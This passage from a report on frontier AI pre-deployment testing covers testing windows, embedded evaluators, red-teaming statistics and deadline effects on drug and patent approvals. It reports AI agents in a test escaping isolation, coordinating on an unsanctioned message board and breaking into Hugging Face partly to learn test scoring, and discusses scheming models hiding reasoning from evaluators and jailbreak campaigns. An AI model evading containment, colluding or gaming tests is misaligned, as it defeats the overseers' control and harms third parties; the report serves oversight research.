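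Another concern is that testers with enough access could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and those who work for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. These risks depend more on what testers can see than on how long they have, so they are a weak reason to choose three days over twenty. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage them with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and connections that let testers study a model without copying it. They also suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that less time is spent negotiating.

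Sometimes outsiders cannot realistically run the test themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Finding out how dangerous a malicious user could make it required large-scale retraining, which few organisations outside the major AI companies can do. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, whose comments led to changes in the final procedure. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but assessors who review another team's experiments may miss dangers that the team did not think to look for.

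OpenAI also asks domain experts to try a model on tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts designed biological scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They used a version that never refuses a request, so they didn't have to spend their limited time getting past its safeguards.

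Better access can also save time. A tester who can read a model's reasoning can more easily tell whether it couldn't do a task or deliberately held back. Seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word lets a tester estimate how likely a specific harmful answer is without sampling thousands.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- Testers of a minor update might need only to send requests and read the answers.
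- A large jump in capability calls for some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the company built and tested it.
- The fullest access, including the ability to retrain the model, may be suitable when the deployment decision depends on the outside result.

They consider time separately from these levels. Two weeks with the fullest access might reveal more than four weeks of only sending requests, so a rule that sets only a number of days can't guarantee a thorough test.

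### Twenty business days or thirty calendar days

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most severe risks and most testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, uses the same number, on the grounds that evaluators often need that long to complete the stages of testing a substantially new system. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes both passages.

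Both texts allow exceptions, since the code refers to "most" risks and AEF-1 says "often". This flexibility makes sense because rerunning existing questions on a minor update may take two days, while Apollo's unfinished experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 might have taken more than 20. But neither passage indicates how much more testers find in the fourth week than in the first, which a company would need to know to weigh the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks.

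On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the U.S. government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier version, which Trump declined to sign because of concerns about stifling innovation, allowed 90 days. The length of access was the only substantive difference between the two versions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The change to 30 days was therefore a political compromise rather than an estimate of how long the tests would take.

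The American order allows at most 30 calendar days of access, or about 21 business days, which is roughly the shortest period the EU code considers appropriate for most risks. The American tests also cover only hacking. The order rules out any mandatory licence or government clearance for new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The government can therefore use the 30 days to learn about a model and prepare defences, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

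*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August officials had finished the testing framework the order required. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the tests and the thresholds for choosing models are classified. So outsiders may be unable to tell whether 30 days is enough.

### Harm before release

A model can be dangerous before the public gets it, but all these periods are based on the assumption that the danger starts at release. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking so that it could measure the agents' full abilities. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from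 one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, most apparently to learn how the test was scored.

A longer access window before release could not have prevented this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint would have been too late, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, drawing a broader conclusion: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

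METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already warned eighteen months earlier that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could cause harm during internal use, and that thieves could steal it from storage. METR accepted that testing before release can prevent many harms, but it also wanted companies to test earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and improve their security.

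A longer test before release prevents less harm if much of the harm occurs earlier. Suppose an unchecked model would do 10 units of harm, all after release, and that one week of testing would prevent 50% of it and four weeks would prevent 80%. The extra three weeks would then prevent 3 units. If 6 of the 10 units would instead occur during training, testing and internal use, the extra weeks would prevent only 1.2 units, which is 30% of the remaining 4. The other 6 would occur however long the final test lasted.

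Longer testing can add to the risk by giving a version with weaker safeguards more time to escape its test environment. This is a reason for better isolation and monitoring, not necessarily for less testing. But Chan warned in Axios that such measures help but don't solve the problem, because it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

A check before release is still useful because release can give millions of people access to a model, including some who intend harm. The Hugging Face incident shows that a company also makes a deployment decision when it first connects a model to its own computers and gives it work to do.

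### A fixed wait before internal use

One response, proposed by a writer posting as annawang in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (November 11, 2026), is to delay a company's own use of a new model. For each checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact contents. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together or a model remembers earlier tasks, take longer to appear in more capable models.

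The hash would address the old problem of testers receiving one version while the company uses another, since any change to the model would change the hash. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer could continue training during the wait because, annawang argues, a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release a checkpoint early for a single purpose, such as stopping a harmful model that was already loose.

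A fixed wait would also give a company less reason to rush its testers. If the company cannot use the model for 30 days anyway, finishing the tests in five saves no time. But the rule would not ensure that anybody used the other 25 days well.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a different wait, in which a company would not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period. The wait is mainly meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

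| Rule or proposal | Period | Approximate business days | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days | 20 | Outside evaluation |
| AEF-1 | At least 20 business days, often | 20 | Outside evaluation of substantially new systems |
| US order | Up to 30 days | Up to 21 | Voluntary early access for the government |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 7 to 64 | All internal use except safety testing |
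| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | 43 to 64 | Use in improving future models |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | 10 | Use in improving future models |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer grossly inadequate. His criticism concerns the speed of AI progress, which two forecasts suggest the wait would slow only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 14-day waits would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both forecasts rely on the same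 group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Fourteen days would be an improvement for testers, since most windows in the first table were shorter. Testers would benefit only if Anthropic gave them the model on the first day, and the commitment as quoted by Häggström does not mention outside testing. It also covers only research that improves future models, so staff could give the new model other work immediately, and the wait would not prevent every kind of harm inside the company.

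*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can keep building on a powerful model while the public and most outside researchers have no experience with it.

### Assessors inside the company

Another response is to place outside assessors inside the company for months, so they can follow a model through training, testing and internal use. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed this idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

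Anthropic had just announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic conceded that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but neither source existed yet. That same month, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Accenture would struggle to meet the condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In October, Anthropic announced that it had also given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

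In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 4,100 person-hours, compared with 144 for a team of six with three working days. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can reveal such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether it would show in the model's reasoning. The agreement lets Apollo explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so if Apollo reaches no verdict, readers should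 find it easier to understand why.

Testing a model throughout training might reveal what a test at the end would miss. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides both its actions and its reasoning well. An earlier checkpoint might not yet be able to do both. For example, if tests of the final checkpoint would expose 40% of scheming models, and tests of earlier checkpoints would expose half of the rest, together they would expose 70%. But the total would stay at 40% if the models that hid successfully at the end had also done so throughout training. Apollo accepts that scheming could emerge in a way that no test would catch at any stage.

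Embedded assessors can also examine more than the model checkpoint, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents and how staff respond to an alarm. These safeguards matter to a deployment decision because the same model can be much more dangerous in a company that does not watch it closely.

More time inside the company does not guarantee more influence over its decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding assessors may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block a model's public release or internal use if the model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still too weak to settle them.

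## How much more do red teams find with more hours?

Red teams usually keep finding new kinds of failure as they spend more hours, but each new kind tends to take longer to find than the last. Adding a specialist from a new field may help more than giving the same people extra hours, though there is little evidence for this. How much safer a longer search makes the system depends on what the developer fixes and how harmful the rare failures are. This evidence concerns whole systems. The campaigns with published hours did not give similar teams different amounts of time, so much of the answer comes from probability theory.

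### What goes into a budget

A red-teaming budget consists of the number of experts, the hours each one works, their range of specialties, and their access to the model. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours from over 400 outside testers and experts, an average of about 12 hours each. Thirty people working 170 hours each would provide about the same total, with fewer backgrounds among them but more time for each person to follow up difficult leads.

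Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how OpenAI chooses its testers. Staff first consider who might misuse the model and whom it could harm, drawing on early test results and past problems. For GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. The outside experts can then broaden or narrow these priorities.

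The right kind of access depends on what testers want to learn. They can find out early what a model can do by testing a version without safeguards, but the findings may be out of date by release. To look for gaps in the safeguards, they can test a version that includes them. Only the released product has every protection, and the public is already using it by then.

### Documented budgets and yields

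OpenAI's figures on red teaming GPT-5 are unusually detailed. In some campaigns, red teamers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers it should refuse to give. In another, they looked for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads.

| GPT-5 campaign | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 testers with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of them practically useful to an attacker |
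| FAR.AI, a research group | 80 hours over a week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible complete attack, with much worse output |
| Testers on Gray Swan's public platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports, covering 6 kinds of jailbreak |
| Two groups testing for prompt injections | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| Microsoft | More than 70 experts over several weeks, plus nearly a million conversations | A judgment that GPT-5 was at least as safe as its predecessor o3 in most areas |

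The biologists averaged about 8.2 hours per report and about 127 hours per practically useful report. Because only three reports were useful, the true average for those could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 610 hours. OpenAI says a monitor checking the model's answers would have blocked all three.

In 80 hours, FAR.AI found no complete attack that kept output quality high, but that is too little time to be reassuring. A team that finds such an attack every 27 hours on average has about a 5% chance of finding none in 80 hours.

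The number of findings also depends on how they are counted. Gray Swan's testers produced 277 results by one count and six by another. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the narrower kind of count, measuring unique, validated weaknesses per unit of time. It also records how severe they are, whether testers can reproduce them, and how many findings are false alarms.

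Earlier red teams had fewer hours. In 2023 Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months, or about six hours a week. The experts found that models could sometimes give detailed, accurate, expert-level information. In 2025 Anthropic described further work with experts and called their conclusions mixed. Even with more hours, experts may still disagree about how dangerous the same answers are.

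Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals for *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. The participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, most often because they contained false information.

After the prompts were written, two medically trained reviewers graded each response, and a third settled disagreements. If each grading took three minutes, the first two reviews alone would have taken 150 person-hours, in addition to the time spent writing prompts. Chang and colleagues found that the errors were often subtle and slow to verify, so the real figure may be higher.

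### The discovery curve

Common failures tend to appear early because every attempt is another chance to run into them. If a kind of failure makes up a share p of all findings, the chance that it has appeared at least once after n findings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding up these chances for every kind gives the expected number of kinds found.

Suppose a system has 125 kinds of failure. Five common kinds each make up 10% of findings, 20 make up 2% each, and 100 rare kinds make up 0.1% each. The table uses the biologists' rate of 8.2 hours per finding.

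| Findings | Person-hours | Kinds found | Chance that the next finding is a new kind | Hours to find another new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 410 | 23 | 24% | 34 |
| 100 | 820 | 32 | 14% | 57 |
| 200 | 1,640 | 43 | 9% | 92 |
| 400 | 3,280 | 58 | 7% | 122 |
| 800 | 6,560 | 80 | 4% | 183 |

The team will almost certainly find all five common kinds in the first 410 hours. After 6,560 hours, it will still have missed about 45 of the rare ones.

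Real curves could flatten faster or more slowly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) considers two shapes. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the findings adds the same number of new kinds, while on a power-law curve it multiplies the number of kinds by the same factor. A team that had found 23 kinds after 50 findings and 32 after 100 would expect 59 kinds after 800 findings on the logarithmic curve and about 86 on the power-law curve. The paper adopts the logarithmic curve as a working assumption and notes that the direct test, counting kinds in growing samples from one use, has not yet been done.

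*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It used 4,961 recorded sessions of people working with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. As the researchers drew sessions at random, the chance that the next one would contain a kind of failure not yet seen started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%.

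These were ordinary sessions, so the curve for a deliberate search could look different. The curve also depends on how finely the software sorted the failures.

### Estimating what is left to find

A real team doesn't know how many kinds of failure exist or how common each one is. It can still use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next finding is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all findings.

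If a team has 200 findings and 30 kinds have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that its next finding will be a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. This works because any one of the 200 findings would have been new to a team that had only the other 199 if its kind appeared nowhere else, which is true of 30 of them. At 8.2 hours per finding, the team should expect to spend about 55 more hours to find another new kind.

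With 200 findings, the estimate is rough. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the true chance within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the estimate, except with probability γ. For 200 findings and 95% confidence, that is 36 percentage points either way, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 51%. The guarantee has to cover the worst case. A common approximation gives about 8% to 22% if another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice.

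The same counts can provide an estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a method called Chao1, which squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 unseen kinds. Statisticians usually treat this as a minimum, because the counts contain little information about very rare kinds.

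Both estimates depend on how the team sorts its findings. If it counts two wordings of the same attack as separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimates will be too high. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) shows that merging categories understates what is missing. Both estimates also assume that findings are independent draws from the same process. Red-teamers break this assumption when they build on one another's discoveries, as OpenAI's biologists did in a shared chat.

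The Gray Swan results illustrate that a low Good–Turing estimate applies only to further reports from similar people with similar access. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each of the six kinds, so none had appeared only once, and the estimate would be zero. None of the 60 examples was a real failure that would have got past the answer monitor. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which had non-public information about the safeguards, found a jailbreak that got past every layer.

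As with failure rates, a team that rechecks the estimate after every finding may stop too early because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary bet that the chance of a new kind of finding is below a chosen limit. In a simplified version with a 10% limit, the bet's value starts at 1. Each session without a new kind multiplies it by 1.05, and each new kind multiplies it by 0.55. The team can stop when the value reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of stopping too early. That takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, and each new kind adds about 13. On the coding records, the full method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%.

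### Comparing two teams

Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate what both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 kinds of failure, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so it probably found about half of all kinds. Since it found 30, the total should be about 60:

total kinds ≈ first team's kinds × second team's kinds / kinds found by both.

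Together the teams found 50 different kinds, which leaves about ten that neither found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if the teams share habits. Suppose there are 100 kinds, but 40 of them occur only in languages that neither team speaks. The teams could still produce lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common and estimate that ten kinds were missing, when the true number is 50. Less extreme similarities also lower the estimate. If both teams learned from the same manual or try the easiest attacks first, their lists will overlap more than lists from independent searches would.

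If the teams divide up the work, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Lists of the same length with only five kinds in common would imply a total of 240. The method works best when the teams have different backgrounds, test the same things and don't talk to each other until they finish. OpenAI reports the results of each GPT-5 campaign separately and doesn't report how much they overlap, so outsiders can't make this calculation.

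### More hours or a new specialty

The discovery curve suggests why a new specialist can be worth more than extra hours from an existing team. After 200 findings, the team in the earlier example would find about one new kind of failure in its next 100 hours. Suppose instead that a specialist from another field spends those 100 hours on a separate set of failures with the same mix of common and rare kinds. The specialist would make about 12 findings, covering nine kinds, all new to the team. If the team already had half of those kinds on its list, the specialist would still add four or five.

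This is a favourable example because a newcomer may need time to learn how to test a model. Chang and colleagues therefore put at least one clinician and one computer scientist or engineer at each table. The clinicians suggested ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew ways to test the model's limits. The researchers credit this mix with some of the event's success, but they had no single-specialty tables for comparison. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, also concludes that mixed teams identify weaknesses more comprehensively. Seven of the studies it covers, including Chang's, used red-teaming.

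Specialists may also become more necessary as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge to judge sophisticated answers and more effort to make robust models fail. Red-teamers may therefore find less per hour in 2026 than equally skilled people did in 2023.

### Automated red-teaming

Software can attempt far more attacks than people can. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) found tens of thousands of failures this way, but its method is not guaranteed to find all the critical ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger automated attacker. In a test against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

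That comparison covers prompt injection, which OpenAI trained GPT-Red to perform, and the scenarios came with set goals. So it is weak evidence of how well software would detect an unexpected problem, such as a drug dose that only a pharmacist would recognise as wrong. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

Automation also leaves experts with findings to check. Li and colleagues tested a way to reduce this work, in which an AI labels every session and a more trusted judge checks some of them. Certifying the 10% limit this way took 896 trusted labels instead of 3,045, but it required running 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. At three minutes per label, an expert judge's work would fall from 152 hours to 45. In the experiment, the trusted judge was another AI.

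### Do more findings make a system safer?

Finding a failure makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it, by fixing the fault, limiting the release or holding the system back. The next table gives the share of total harm that fixes would prevent in the earlier system with 125 kinds of failure.

| | After 820 hours | After 6,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All failures equally harmful, every fix works | 86% | 96% |
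| All failures equally harmful, half of the fixes work | 43% | 48% |
| Rare failures 100 times as harmful, every fix works | 17% | 59% |

If all failures are equally harmful, most of the benefit comes from the early hours. When half of the fixes don't work, another 5,740 hours of searching prevents only five percentage points more harm, and repairing the fixes would prevent much more. But if the rare failures are the severe ones, the later hours prevent more than twice as much harm as the first 820, even though they reveal fewer new kinds of failure per hour. The number of new kinds found is therefore a poor guide to when to stop searching. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores severity, while *Blind-Spot Mass* proposes weighting each unseen case by its risk.

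Fixes can work well. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI used its automated attackers in training, the same class succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

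A new version can also bring back old problems. Of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately in Chang's study, 81 received an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because the newer versions had several opportunities to make a mistake. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. Hours spent testing an earlier model remain useful if the developer saves the tests.

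Estimating how often a system fails in normal use requires a random sample of that use, which more red-team findings don't provide. Chang's participants deliberately wrote difficult prompts, so their 20.1% is not the failure rate a hospital should expect. Gray Swan's success rate of about 1% per attempt likewise doesn't mean that 1% of users would get a dangerous answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming as well as feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. The partners' experience is closer to normal use, though they weren't a random sample of users either.

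The number of kinds of failure found may roughly indicate a model's failure rate. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and the number of groups of failures that an automated search found. But a model that makes more errors gives the search more failures to group, which usually produces more groups. A search can also miss a prompt's failures if it runs the prompt only a few times, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes giving further runs to the prompts most likely to have undiscovered failures.

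After release, attackers can quickly put in more hours than the red team. If 500 people each spend ten hours trying to misuse a model, they match the 5,000 hours of red teaming OpenAI reported for GPT-5. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its reward scheme for biology jailbreaks into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme pays for successful attacks instead of hours, so it can draw on many more specialists than a company could hire before a launch.

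## Do deadlines bias the decision to approve?

No known study has randomly assigned deadlines to real AI deployment decisions, so the best evidence comes from expert decisions outside AI. Drug regulators approve many products just before a deadline, and those products seem to have more safety problems later. Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time for each one. These findings suggest that experts with limited time favour whichever decision takes less work to justify. When an AI developer has already set a launch date, releasing the system is probably easier to justify than delaying it.

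### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has promised in return to review 90% of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improve on existing therapies. For other drugs, it was 12 months until 1997, when it fell to 10. The agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

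The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and by month eight the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. For other drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did. None of these peaks existed before 1992.

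Researchers dispute whether the drugs approved near a deadline were less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They initially reported serious problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

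Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not reproduce these numbers. An FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or only about 13 and 11 drugs. By a rough calculation, the near-deadline rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5 times the other rate.

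Carpenter and colleagues (2012) then analysed 337 drugs, adjusting for priority status, the disease treated, how many earlier drugs treated it, the company's experience and the year. The intervals in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
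| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form for any reason | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

FDA economists disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they dealt with both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

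Each side was defending its own work, so a study by a different team is useful. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covered 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). This supports a link between deadlines and safety events, though a weaker one than the earlier estimates suggested.

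### Were the near-deadline drugs different?

Near-deadline drugs might cause more harm even if nobody rushed, because reviewers may finish easy cases early and take until the deadline over difficult ones. This is more plausible than reviewers leaving easy cases until the deadline, which should have led to fewer safety problems among near-deadline drugs than among others. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* reports that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events, which fits the first explanation because a quick review can mean that the case was easy.

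A drug's urgency could also explain some of the link between deadlines and later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems after approval. However, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status and found no sign that the link between deadlines and warnings or safety withdrawals differed between priority drugs and others.

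They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review in the years before 1992, when there was no deadline. If the problems arose only because difficult drugs take that long to review, the earlier drugs should have had just as many, but they had fewer. This is a good check, though it compares different periods, and methods for detecting side effects improved over time. Haste probably explains some of the link, and the difficulty of the cases may explain the rest.

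The FDA also decides the dose, the approved uses and the warnings on the label, often near the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines made the agency rush to finish labels. Some of the later safety problems may therefore come from drugs that deserved approval but got the wrong dose or an incomplete warning. Similarly, AI reviewers could be right to release a system with limits but choose those limits in a hurry.

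### December and the ends of months

Unofficial deadlines can affect decisions. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They knew of no regulator that had to approve a certain number of drugs by the end of December, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Yet December accounted for 15% of American approvals, about twice the average for the other months, and 21% of approvals elsewhere, about three times the average. American approvals were also about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

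Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. This suggests that reviewers were trying to finish pending work before a break.

In the American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs approved for the same disease in other months of the same year. The excess was larger in busy Decembers. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports. The excess remained when the researchers adjusted the American figures for market size, which they needed to do because popular drugs attract more reports even if they are safe.

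Reviewers do not appear to have saved difficult drugs for December. Drugs approved that month were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and they had not spent unusually long under review. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that companies timed risky applications to benefit from a hurried December review, which would have meant applying in February under the ten-month target. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more side effects than others.

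That last result also casts a little doubt on the rushing explanation. If December reviews are worse, drugs due in December should have slightly more side effects on average, since more of them would be reviewed in December. But the difference could be hard to detect with application dates for only 1,890 drugs. For example, if being due in December raised a drug's chance of a December approval by 30 percentage points, a 20% excess of side effects among drugs approved in December would become an excess of about 6% among drugs due in December.

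They estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. On average, regulators there approved 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 side-effect reports each. A 20% excess is about 18,500 extra reports a year, and 7.6% of those would involve a death. The estimate is rough because a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, and many side effects go unreported.

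These drug studies include only approved drugs, so none of them can show whether a deadline makes approval more likely than rejection. The FDA may also reject more drugs in December, but Cohen and colleagues could not see when rejections happened. Studying the question requires records of both approvals and rejections, which the American patent office has.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone who knew the field. This takes an average of 19 hours, including the search for earlier inventions. For most examiners, each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by about 10% to 15%.

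In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study how review time affects grant rates. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The hours in the table are for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The changes in grant rate are for all fields and come from comparing the same examiners at different grades.

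| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
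| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Easier cases probably don't explain this result, because supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group. The patent evidence is therefore stronger than the drug evidence, since drugs were not randomly assigned to deadlines.

Promotions could change examiners' behaviour in other ways. Experience is an unlikely cause of the higher grant rates, because grant rates eventually fell as examiners spent longer at one of the higher grades. Pay is also unlikely, because grant rates did not increase when examiners got a pay rise within a grade, which did not reduce their hours. Lighter supervision does not fully explain the increase, because supervisors check examiners' work less only after the last two promotions in the table, and grant rates rose at the earlier ones too. Frakes and Wasserman still warn that experience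 and promotion are hard to separate, particularly at the lower grades, where most examiners stay only briefly.

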